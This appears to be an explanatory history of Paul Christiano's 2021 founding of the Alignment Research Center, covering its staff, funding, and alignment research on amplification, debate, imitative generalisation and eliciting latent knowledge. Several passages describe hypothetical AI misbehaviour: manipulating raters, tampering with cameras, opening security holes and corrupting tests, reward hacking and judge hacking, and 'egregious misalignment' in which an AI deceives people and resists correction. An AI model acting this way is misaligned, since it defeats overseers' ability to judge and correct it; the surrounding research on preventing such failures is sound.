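# Paul Christiano's founding of the Alignment Research Center in 2021

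## The move from OpenAI, the first staff and the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, announced it in late April 2021 as a one-person operation. He wanted to work out, mostly through theoretical work, how to train AI systems to stay honest with their users even when the systems know much more than the users do. Many readers will know ARC through its evaluation team, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities and became the separate nonprofit METR in December 2023.

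ARC's problem starts with how engineers make a language model. They take a neural network, a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, and run it over a huge amount of text. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the training program adjusts the values to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. After enough text the network has picked up a good deal of grammar and chemistry without anyone writing in the rules or facts. But it has learned to continue text, and a likely continuation need not be true or useful.

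Intent alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its operators want it to do. A medical system that recommends the wrong dose because it misread a chart can be intent-aligned, but one that works out the right dose and then gives whichever answer will please the doctor is not. The definition doesn't specify who the operators should be or whether they want good things. Christiano defended that omission in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread he opened on the forum LessWrong on 30 April 2021. He thought it best to keep alignment techniques separate from decisions about whose values count, and was surprised by how many people disagreed.

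At OpenAI, Christiano's main tool was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, gives each output a score r, and training fits the scores to the person's choices using the rule

P(person prefers A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

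If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either output. If A scores two points higher, the chance that the person picks A is about 88 percent. Further training then shifts the original model towards outputs that score well. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 such choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without a written definition of a backflip. By 2020 his team was using the method on language models that write summaries.

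Other researchers hoped a machine could infer people's values from their behaviour. Christiano thought you might as well ask people "Is this good?" and work on helping them answer better, because realistic versions of the inference method would not fix the cases where people get that question wrong. But under RLHF, people can rate a false answer highly, and training then rewards it. His earlier proposal, iterated amplification, was meant to address this by giving the rater help from many copies of the model.

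### Leaving OpenAI

Christiano has a doctorate in statistical learning theory from Berkeley, according to his website. He learned practical machine learning as a graduate student, then chose to do applied work at OpenAI. He had generally expected to return to conceptual questions, and OpenAI did not seem to him the best place to work on them. He said in the April thread that he would probably have left sooner, but the departure of a colleague, Geoffrey Irving, had put him in charge of the alignment team. He left at the end of January 2021 and spent three months on planning, some theory, paperwork and time off before announcing ARC.

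Christiano was one of many people leaving OpenAI. The company had recently announced the departure of Dario Amodei and a handful of colleagues, who planned a new project with less product development and more research. In the comments on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, forum readers kept a running list of departures that included Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Daniela Amodei, Amanda Askell and several others. The new project became Anthropic, and a later commenter estimated that about 90 percent of the people under discussion had gone there.

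Asked whether the departures from OpenAI had a common reason, Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others. He wrote that it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he had left around the same time, but explained only his own reasons. Many of the people he used to talk with had gone, which made staying less valuable to him and talking to people outside more valuable. The departures had also shaken up safety work at OpenAI, and he felt it was a good moment to hand over his team, though he added that this last thought might have been a rationalisation.

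Christiano's departure doesn't seem to have been a break with OpenAI. One forum reader wondered what alignment research would be left there, and another answered that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team. Christiano was tentatively enthusiastic about that team's work and still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied alignment, which meant using the best available methods to make the best models of the time behave.

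He had two arguments for such teams. If alignment turned out not to be very hard, the danger would be that people did a sloppy job under pressure at the critical moment, and a team with years of practice would be the best protection. If it turned out to be very hard and needed big new ideas, somebody inside the laboratories would have to test those ideas and put them to use. He had spent much of his time at OpenAI getting this kind of effort started. When a reader asked what work he was proudest of, he gave two candidates. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it, and the other was the line of theory that ran from his early blog posts to his new project.

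The second argument also explains why Christiano would leave an applied team despite believing in such teams. If the big ideas are missing, people have to look for them, and he thought he was better placed to do that elsewhere. A university did not appeal to him for this work. He thought working alone was fine for people who already understood the field and had a project one person could manage, but only a stopgap for most others.

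### The plan for reaching the laboratories

Christiano described a "relatively concrete/straightforward" way for ARC, which had no laboratory of its own, to change what companies do through theoretical work. ARC would look for an algorithm, or at least the main ideas for one, that worked well in practice, that laboratories could adopt immediately, and that would leave everyone better prepared for harder alignment problems later. It would then show that the ideas were valuable.

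Christiano expected companies to adopt ARC's ideas in several ways at once. ARC could publish the ideas, talk to people at the labs and consult for labs that wanted help with implementation. It could also advise outsiders who were pressing companies to take alignment seriously and needed to know what to ask for. If the companies still refused, he thought researchers in the field would at least have a single proposal they felt good about and could campaign for. He hoped to later offer specific advice about training methods and when to deploy a model. Some companies would follow it because they cared, and others might do so to look responsible to employees, funders or competitors, a motive he was also happy to use.

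In April 2021 Christiano saw a good chance that the theory would bring large improvements in alignment within a few years, and a good chance that leading laboratories would then adopt them.

Christiano himself raised objections to the plan when a reader asked him to imagine that, a hundred years on, his research had clearly done harm, and to explain what had happened. The first item on his list was that he might have crowded out people who would have done the work better, but who felt obliged to engage with his writing first or assumed that he had the problem under control. The second was that he might argue persuasively for something false. Two dangers further down the list bear directly on the plan to supply laboratories with alignment methods. People running irresponsible projects could use his work as social cover, to look as if they were contributing to alignment. The methods might also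 speed up the arrival of dangerous AI, either because nobody can build a very powerful system without them or because they let developers profit from systems that would otherwise be too hard to control.

Christiano did not think these risks came close to outweighing the benefits. He argued that even if he spent all his time trying to advance AI, he would be a small part of a very large effort, whereas he was a much larger part of the small effort on alignment. He worried more that the work would make no difference at all. One reader objected that if people concerned about AI risk are right about important things the rest of the field has missed, they may also be able to speed up AI out of proportion to their numbers. The reader has a point, because Christiano's argument is weakest for people with unusual insight. RLHF is the natural test case, since it made language models much easier to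 sell as well as easier to steer. Christiano had already made an exception for cases where alignment work isn't helping much, so his argument depends heavily on whether ARC's research would succeed.

### Mark Xu and the first hiring round

Another reader asked whether ARC would end up as three researchers and a few understudies or as a group of thirty. Christiano hoped to hire a few people in 2021, and his median guess was two researchers. If things went fairly well, he pictured ARC doubling in size every one to two years for a while, and he would be surprised if he wanted to stop growing it before it reached ten people. The first hires would probably be theorists like himself, though he could imagine doing enough theory alone to change his mind about it and hire for other work.

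The Alignment Research Center's *ARC is hiring!* listed Christiano and Mark Xu as its research staff. The bibliography in EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* dates it to 14 December 2021. Christiano was still alone in late April, so Xu must have joined between then and mid-December. ARC also took on its first research intern around this time, according to the charity database entry Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*.

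Xu had been blogging about reasoning and AI alignment. His post "Strong Evidence is Common", which is under 300 words long, opens with someone asking his name. He answers "Mark Xu", and the other person immediately believes something that would have been a wild guess a second earlier. Xu also wrote "Intermittent Distillations", a series of research summaries that he described as a low-budget version of researcher Rohin Shah's alignment newsletter, and he worked through other people's proposals for checking whether a trained model has learned the goal its trainers intended. His background was more that of a clear explainer than an established academic, which fits what ARC was looking for.

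In its December post, ARC sought one or two more researchers in early 2022 and did not require research experience. It most wanted people who were excited about inventing training algorithms and then finding the cases that break them. This exercise was central to ARC's first report, on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. Experience designing algorithms or proving theorems would help. Applicants had a two-hour remote interview, then spent a day at the Berkeley office, and did a longer trial if they could. Full-time salaries ranged from $150,000 to $400,000 a year, and interns earned $15,000 a month.

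ARC did pay at that level. The charity directory Give Freely, using the 2022 tax return, lists Xu's pay for that year as $365,792 and Christiano's as zero. Xu was still publishing research on ARC's website in September 2024, according to the posts listed on his forum profile. In September 2026, ARC's staff page listed five full-time researchers: Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Xu was not among them.

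Christiano's forecast was close for 2021, when ARC had one researcher and an intern against his guess of two researchers. Its accuracy after that depends on whom you count. The database Intellispect lists eight employees for 2022, and Cause IQ lists 28 for 2023, well ahead of even the faster doubling rate. But those totals include the evaluation team, and during 2023 the theory side hired only two staff and hosted five visitors. Doubling every two years from two researchers in December 2021 would have given about ten by September 2026, twice the actual number. Christiano had attached his forecast to a story in which things went "pretty well", so the shortfall might be a bad sign for the theory. It is weak evidence, though, because a small group may suit this kind of work, and Christiano himself spent part of the period as technical lead at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

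### The money

ARC's tax return for 2021 shows revenue of $475,650 and expenses of $153,352, according to the database Grantable, which draws its figures from the US tax authority. That left about $322,000, enough for two more years at the same rate of spending. In December 2021 ARC was not looking for donations.

The donors of that first year are not public. US law lets a charity of this kind keep donors' names out of the public copy of its tax return. A reader commenting on the forum copy of the Alignment Research Center's hiring post asked where the money came from and guessed Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that works closely with the foundation Good Ventures. The records don't support that guess for 2021. Open Philanthropy's grants database has two entries for ARC, both from 2022, and the foundation grants listed in Granted's *Alignment Research Center* also start in 2022.

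The Alignment Research Center's first large new expense was a competition in January and February 2022 for proposals to solve ELK. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. This was more than ARC had spent in all of 2021, and most of the money it had left over.

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 for general support, describing ARC's aim as developing alignment strategies that industry could adopt today and that would still work on future systems. Its brief notice of the grant mentions no conflict of interest, but the two organisations had ties. Give Freely's copy of ARC's 2022 return lists Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as treasurer. Cause IQ records no pay for him in 2023, so he had no obvious financial stake.

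In July 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes mostly small grants to individuals and projects, paid for a retreat where winners of the ELK competition could meet each other and professional researchers. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the amount as $72,000 in the highlights of the fund's payout report and as $54,543 in the detailed entry, without explaining the difference. Asya Bergal, who assessed the application, disclosed that she worked for Open Philanthropy and wrote that the views were her own. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 percent of the fund's money that year.

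ARC's largest grant of 2022 came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $2,179,000 for ARC, more than twice the next largest grant on the list and equal to nearly half of ARC's revenue for the year. In the S-process, several recommenders each estimate how much good another dollar would do at each applicant, and the funder decides how far to trust each recommender. The grant's size is not evidence of wide agreement, because the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everybody likes a little.

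In 2022 ARC received $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC concluded that the money belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the full amount aside until it could work out how to return it responsibly. ARC called this an easy decision for an organisation in its position, because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters were willing to fill the gap. It acknowledged that the question was harder for charities that had already spent their FTX money. In 2024 ARC reported that it had returned the grant to the bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses.

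Also in November 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a second grant to ARC, of $1.25 million over two years. The amount was the same as the FTX grant, so it may have been meant to replace it, but Open Philanthropy described it only as a follow-up to its March support.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $475,650 | $153,352 | Grantable |
| 2022 | $4.5 million | $1.4 million | Intellispect |
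| 2023 | $10.0 million | $6.3 million | Cause IQ |

Much of ARC's growth in 2023 had little to do with the theoretical research that Christiano had left OpenAI to pursue. The charity Founders Pledge, for example, made a grant of $1,846,000 specifically for the evaluation team. In 2024, after that team had left, ARC made a single grant of $4.5 million, and its assets fell by half, to $3.7 million. Given the timing, the 2024 grant was probably the team's share of the money.

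## Iterated amplification and why Christiano looked beyond it

The theory Christiano left OpenAI to work on began with a weakness of RLHF, which works only while people can tell good output from bad. In a December 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he gave the example of an AI that writes your email to a friend. You can say which of two drafts you prefer, but an AI that has sent a hundred billion emails may know better than you which one will go down well. You could wait for your friend's reply and rate the whole exchange, or wait three years and rate the friendship. Waiting makes the result easier to judge but gives the AI more room to manipulate whatever you are judging by. If the AI writes an infrastructure bill, you may not be able to tell whether it is better than a rival bill.

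When people can't judge an AI's work, developers tend to train it on something they can measure instead. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned that an AI trained to maximise user satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Their alternative, iterated amplification, keeps a person as the judge.

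### How amplification works

Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. A person splits the question into parts, asking how useful each design is, what it would cost, and what could go wrong. Copies of the current model answer the parts. The person weighs the answers and picks a design, which involves value judgements as well as facts. The model is then trained to give that combined answer directly, and the process repeats with copies of the improved model.

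Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the model X, and the person working with several copies of the model Amplify^H(X). Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question Q and asks a subquestion Q1, which X answers with A1. After k subquestions H gives a final answer A, and the system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H', learns from the transcripts to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers.
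3. H' takes H's place, and Amplify^H'(X) answers a much larger number of questions.
4. X learns to predict those answers from the questions alone.

At the start X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and X can learn only what H can do alone. Once X has learned to answer easy questions, H can use it to help answer slightly harder ones. X is therefore always learning from a system slightly better than itself.

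The amount of human work that each answer stands in for could grow quickly. Suppose H spends ten minutes on a question and asks ten subquestions, and X has already learned to match what H can do alone. After one round, an answer from X stands in for 11 sessions of human work, one for the question and ten for its parts. After two rounds it stands in for 1 + 10 × 11 = 111 sessions, after three for 1,111, and after four for 11,111, which is about 1,850 hours, or 46 working weeks. Nobody has to do all that work, because each training answer still takes just one session and ten calls to X.

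Errors can grow in the same way. If H needs all ten subanswers to be right and each has a 99 percent chance, H receives ten correct answers about 90 percent of the time. Another layer built on those answers would lower this to 37 percent, unless training corrected some of the mistakes.

The method assumes that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The improvement can be small, since X can learn even from a system that is 10 percent better. Christiano and colleagues thought the assumption was likely to hold because human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model would not have the internal politics that organisations do. The idea became popular among alignment researchers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) notes that many of the approaches it lists use the basic amplification framework.

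### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five puzzles with known answers. A short program took the place of H and split each question by fixed rules.

| Task | What X had to work out | Questions put to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after many repeats of the same shuffle | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
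| Union find | The label of the group that contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

In the shuffling task, H could look up where one shuffle sends an item. To find where an item lands after 40 shuffles, H asked X where it lands after 20, then where an item starting from that place lands after 20 more. During training, X never saw the correct answers to the harder questions, only the answers this process produced.

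For comparison, the team also trained models directly on the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, though it took modestly more training steps than this ordinary training and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed at most 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question. The amplified model still trained on a great many answers, but the system generated them itself, and an expert's time would usually be the scarcer resource.

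The experiment showed that a model could learn from its own amplified answers without those answers degrading into nonsense. It did not test the assumption about people, because the program standing in for H already had a correct way to split every question. Christiano and colleagues said their results did not show whether humans can split up interesting real problems.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

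Evidence about people came from a related method, debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to argue in front of a human judge. The agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told AXRP in April 2021 that debate was "pretty closely related" to amplification. Both methods break a question into parts, but a debater answers the parts while defending an answer to the whole question.

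Debate is attractive because the judge needn't read everything. In the example with ten subquestions at each of four levels, the judge could follow one path of four steps instead of checking 11,111 answers. If the overall answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the honest debater can lead the judge to it. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge with limited time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

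In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judges. The debaters argued about physics problems involving icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track. Judges had to pass a test of critical reasoning but get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they would need the debate.

Dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what their words meant halfway through. Barnes and Christiano added rules to counter this, including a form of cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later question that copy, which hasn't seen the rest of the debate. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

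No new rule solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is at fault. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without making progress on finding the factors.

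A judge might spot the dishonest argument in that example, since it looks so different from an honest one. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, the debater picks a plausible supporting claim that has about a 50 percent chance of being true even if the overall answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each statement by splitting it in the same way. In Barnes and Christiano's formal-logic version, every split doubles the number of steps, and exactly one step is false.

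After ten splits there are 1,024 steps, and the honest debater can say only that each has about a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the error, and needs to check 512 for an even chance. The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones are often long too. One pair of honest physics arguments had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The dishonest debater can always claim that such an argument contains a mistake somewhere.

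One reader suggested making both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, so that each could quote the other's weak points. The reply was that this works only if the arguments are short enough to write out. That gives up much of the original hope of checking arguments far too long for anyone to write. Amplification has a similar problem. H may split a question into parts that X can't answer, and nobody can reliably tell a bad split from a good one without working through everything below it.

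Barnes and Christiano found that they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. That is good evidence that the problem isn't confined to odd cases like RSA-2048. But they hadn't systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors, and they described the problem as a possible limit on the methods. Debate might still help people check arguments they couldn't follow alone.

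Researchers have since returned to debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, from 2024, explains that the problem is hard to avoid because a calculation that is short for an AI can become impossibly long when broken into steps that a person can judge. In June 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind proposed prover-estimator debate. One model splits the question into parts, and the other estimates a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without doing much more computation than a dishonest one. One assumption is roughly that small errors in the probabilities don't change the final answer, which seems to rule out arguments where one mistake in a thousand steps makes the conclusion wrong.

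Practical results are mixed. In a July 2026 research update that links to Barnes and Christiano, training through debate made the models' proposals more accurate, but the models also learned to exploit the judge ("RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking").

### Knowledge that no decomposition reaches

Some knowledge doesn't come from a chain of reasoning that someone could check. Christiano's example on AXRP was the height of the Eiffel Tower. You can't work it out by splitting the question into easier ones; somebody has to go and look. Training gives a neural network a huge number of facts like this, along with habits of judgement that resemble an expert's intuition. People could in principle go through all the training data and draw their own conclusions. But amplification has to split the work into parts that the trained model can also handle, and a model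 that can give the tower's height may not be able to work out how to find it.

In 2020 Christiano began using the term "inaccessible information" for knowledge that people can't get at. Information is accessible if you can check it yourself, or if a model trained on things you can check also reports it correctly. For example, if a model predicts what Alice will say next, you can check the prediction by waiting for her to speak, but you can't check what it reports about her thoughts, even if it has to track them to predict her words. Rewarding the model for plausible answers about her thoughts may only train it to say what you would believe.

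Christiano argued that this could leave people at a serious disadvantage. A company that judged every decision by easily measured results would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill. People who could ask their AI only about things they can check would be in a similar position, while an AI with a long-term goal of its own might use everything it knew to pursue it. People need to know specifically whether a plan is really good for them, but almost any long-term goal that rewards gaining influence would be enough to make an AI dangerous.

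At that point Christiano doubted that amplification or debate could solve alignment on their own, although he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy to scale up. A month later he was more optimistic because he had an idea for supplying what they lacked. He called it learning the prior, and *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) gives a simpler version.

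Suppose every husky in a set of labelled dog photos is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom mean "husky", and then fail on a husky standing on grass. Barnes's version searches for written instructions, Z, that a person could use to label the photos. It gives each candidate a score:

score(Z) = log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(label | photo, Z) over all the photos.

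Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the instructions before seeing the data. The other term measures how well a person who trusts the instructions would predict the labels. For example, "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with white pixels at the bottom" might both give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 photos. Using natural logarithms, each rule then scores −10.5 for fit. If a person gives the sensible rule a prior of 1 in 10 and the pixel rule 1 in 10,000, the totals are −12.8 and −19.7. The sensible rule scores higher, and people can use it to label the new photos.

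For a powerful model, Z would have to hold everything useful that the network could learn. By the end of 2021 Christiano thought the method was "completely screwed" if Z had to be text. A network can have billions of adjustable values, and searching for a text that long would be far harder than training the network. Even if the search succeeded, the text might not help much. If the network had learned to simulate atoms, a person could read the atoms' positions from the text without being able to tell where the people were.

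Barnes also considered making Z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then use the network without following every calculation, but they would need to know the notes were right. If the part that detects snow were labeled "husky detector", the network would do just as well on the training photos. Someone who looked inside might notice that ears and fur didn't affect the result. For knowledge much stranger than dog breeds, it wasn't clear that any set of notes would let a person understand what the network had learned.

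### What ARC kept and what it dropped

In the April 2021 thread, Christiano traced the theory that led to ARC back to approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. He then moved on to informed oversight, the problem of giving an overseer enough information to rate those actions well, and then to iterated amplification. The last steps were "getting a clear picture of the limits of iterated amplification" and starting his new project. He wrote that some of these steps had been very hard at the time, but nearly all now seemed obvious.

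Between 2012 and 2014, Christiano dismissed imitation learning, which trains a model to copy what people do, and more or less gave up on machine learning as a route to alignment. He saw his mistake only when he tried to write down carefully why he thought those approaches were doomed. Amplification, in which a model learns to copy a person with assistants, depends on imitation learning.

ARC still required alignment methods to be competitive, meaning that a method shouldn't make the resulting AI much weaker than one built without it. Inaccessible information mattered so much to Christiano because an aligned AI that couldn't use some of its knowledge on people's behalf might lose out to an unaligned AI that could use all of its own for its own ends.

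Christiano still wanted AI to help human judges. If machine learning suddenly advanced to a dangerous level, he expected laboratories to want RLHF with the best evaluations they could find, and he thought the earlier work on debate and amplification would be moderately useful for those evaluations. He remained a funder and board member of Elicit, a research assistant whose makers hoped to train AI by splitting large tasks into smaller ones.

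Christiano gave up the hope that splitting up questions would be enough to bring out everything a model knows. He also moved away from experiments with human debaters. He and Barnes had concluded that machine-learning experiments or theory would be better ways to study whether people can trust what a model has learned from data. Christiano chose theory. "Now I just stare at whiteboards," he told AXRP, after years of mostly writing code.

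In December 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem of translating between a model's way of representing the world and a person's. Its example was a model that predicts what cameras will show. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was happening. The model might contain information about the tampering, but the people choosing a plan would see only the happy faces.

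## Christiano's case for worst-case theory

Christiano chose theory because he wanted a training method that would stay safe whatever neural networks learned. Most proposals for avoiding disaster depend on facts that nobody knew in 2021, such as how networks behave in new situations and how they change as they get larger. In *My research methodology* (2021), he argued that it should be possible to avoid at least the worst failures without knowing those facts.

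He called such a failure egregious misalignment, meaning that an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The term covers a model that hides a plan because people would stop it, but not one that gives bad travel advice. In the comments on his post, Christiano compared egregious misalignment to unzipping a malicious file and finding that your computer now logs your keystrokes and sends them to a stranger. You don't need to know much about how compression works to think that careful programmers could have prevented that.

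An early version of the post called egregious misalignment extreme and somewhat strange. A commenter objected that it is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything. Christiano changed the wording but kept his view, arguing that programmers also produce insecure software by default but can still avoid it. The comparison is fair but limited, because people already know how to write a safer unzipping program, while nobody could yet write the equivalent for a very capable AI.

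### Proposing and breaking

The worst-case method alternates between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or isn't competitive. The story needn't be likely. Christiano treated it as plausible until he found that it contradicted itself or something he knew about the world. The ELK report presents the same method as a game between a builder, who proposes algorithms, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail.

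Suppose the builder starts with reinforcement learning and writes the reward by hand. A cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin. The breaker points out that the robot can earn more points by tipping the bin over and putting the same rubbish back.

The builder then has people rate videos of what the AI predicts its cameras will show, and the AI picks a plan whose video they would rate highly. The breaker replies with the camera tampering described earlier, since faked footage can look better than footage of any real future.

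Christiano added details to check that this story held together. He imagined the AI designing a computing cluster. It changes some settings in a way that opens a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the tests people use to judge the cluster. Christiano thought something like this was likely eventually, though far from certain. The story only had to be plausible to rule out plain human feedback.

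If the builder adds AI assistants, as in iterated amplification, the breaker can point to knowledge that a network learns from data and that nobody can split into parts. The next proposal is imitative generalisation, which searches for instructions that people find plausible and that predict the data. The breaker imagines an AI that predicts videos by simulating atoms. A note explaining which atoms make up a person would not improve the predictions, but it would make the instructions less probable. Under the scoring rule in the previous section, a note with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would lower the score by 6.9 points, so the search would leave it out.

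Christiano then noticed a flaw in the breaker's story, which was that a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But he could repair the story by supposing that the AI reasons about much of the world roughly, in concepts that are still foreign to people. This brought back the original difficulty, and it was the builder's turn again.

### Why paper might be faster than experiments

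One good failure story is enough to reject an algorithm, but finding out how it behaves in practice can take months. Christiano and colleagues thought they could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to build and run one. They could also study problems that the models of 2021 were too weak to show. They worried that people might urgently need the answers very soon after experiments on those problems became easy.

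The method also lets researchers use very simple cases, since an algorithm that is supposed to work everywhere has to work there too. Mark Xu gives an example in *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*. Two cameras, x and y, watch a diamond:

x = d or h_x

y = d or h_y

Here d means that the diamond is present, and h_x and h_y mean that someone has hacked camera x or camera y, respectively. Each camera shows a diamond if the diamond is there or someone has hacked that camera. The right answer to "Is the diamond there?" is d. "Both cameras show it" is a tempting substitute, but it is also true when someone has hacked both cameras, even if the diamond is gone.

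If nobody ever hacks one camera without the other, both formulas become "d or h". Swapping d and h then changes nothing, so no rule based only on the formulas can tell a diamond from a hack. Xu then asked what a real case would contain that the simple one left out. He moved quickly between inventing cases, writing algorithms and breaking them, and would start to worry if he spent more than about three days on one of these alone.

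Many people doubted that researchers could learn much about real networks from such simple cases, since real networks don't reason in neat formulas. Christiano agreed that real networks would be messier, but expected powerful ones to include steps that resemble logical deduction or updating on evidence. He knew of no alignment method that worked because a model was complicated, so he doubted that a method that failed on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. This is a good reason to start with simple cases, but a weaker reason to reject a method because of one strange case, since real networks might never reason that way.

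Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a strategy for which he couldn't tell a plausible story of failure. Part of his optimism came from theoretical computer science, where researchers surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. If he failed, he expected to find simple situations in which misalignment looked unavoidable, and he thought these would be valuable too.

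Computer scientists can specify a hard case exactly, but nobody can write down every detail of a story about the world. Christiano acknowledged this difference, and pointed out that before cryptographers had precise definitions, they also told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret.

Christiano was not arguing against experiments, since he thought there was perhaps an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only practical work would matter. Even a very good algorithm on paper would need years of practical work, which he expected to exceed the theoretical work by orders of magnitude.

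### Honest answers and predicted answers

In 2021 the method led Christiano to a narrower question. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagined training an AI both to make money for its owner and to answer questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, the owner wants it to say so. The simplest approach is to train its answers on questions that people can reliably answer themselves, and hope that it also answers other questions honestly.

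Training could produce a direct translator, which puts the AI's own knowledge into words, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say. The two give the same answers whenever the person is right, so a training set made up of those cases doesn't distinguish them. Their answers differ when the AI knows something the person doesn't, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer. In these posts, Christiano called the simulator the instrumental policy, a term that also covered any model that answers well only to score well in training.

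He saw two reasons why training might favour the simulator. An AI that works among people already has to predict them, so it could reuse that ability instead of learning to translate its thoughts into language. And if people make mistakes in the training answers, the simulator can copy those mistakes and score better than an honest model.

*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which Christiano wrote shortly before the post on the naive strategy, proposed a remedy. He explained it by counting bits, or yes-or-no choices. If training favours simple models, each extra bit in a model's description halves its chance of being chosen. Suppose the AI's picture of the world takes about a trillion bits. A translator takes another 10,000 bits, because it has to encode what words mean. A simulator takes another 1,000, because it only has to point to the part of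 the picture that predicts people. Ordinary training would then favour the simulator by 9,000 bits.

Christiano's idea was to train one model with two outputs, a translator and a simulator, and use their agreement to fill in part of the picture:

1. Training specifies both outputs and half of the world picture, but nothing about how people answer questions. This takes N/2 + 11,000 bits.
2. Training fills in the other half, including how people talk, and accepts only versions in which the two outputs agree on the training questions.

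If a random picture of people is no more likely than a random translator to use language correctly, only one in 2^10,000 versions would pass. The requirement to agree therefore leaves training with 10,000 fewer bits to specify, so the second stage takes N/2 − 10,000 bits. The total is N + 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone.

That only produces a tie. To break it, Christiano added questions that a person answering quickly gets wrong but a more careful process, perhaps with AI help, gets right. The output people will use has to match the careful answers, so a simulator of the quick process fails. A simulator of the careful process might take 2,000 bits.

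| Output that people use | Second output | Bits needed beyond N |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Simulator of quick answers | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Direct translator | Simulator of careful answers | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
| Simulator of careful answers | Simulator of careful answers | 2,000 |
| Simulator of quick answers | Any | Doesn't fit the data |

The option that fits the data with the least computation now gives honest answers. The training answers must still be good enough not to penalise honesty, so Christiano suggested comparing pairs of answers and using only the comparisons where people were sure which was better. Some mistakes would do no harm. If neither people nor the model detect a chair hidden behind another, the wrong answer doesn't push the model towards simulating people.

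The arithmetic shows how honesty could win, but the numbers are only illustrative. Christiano called the assumptions behind them "somewhat-heroic" and doubted that many of the details would hold up. In his next post, he wrote that he didn't think he had succeeded. A researcher who had worked on the idea with him then published *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which identified many more problems and patched some of them.

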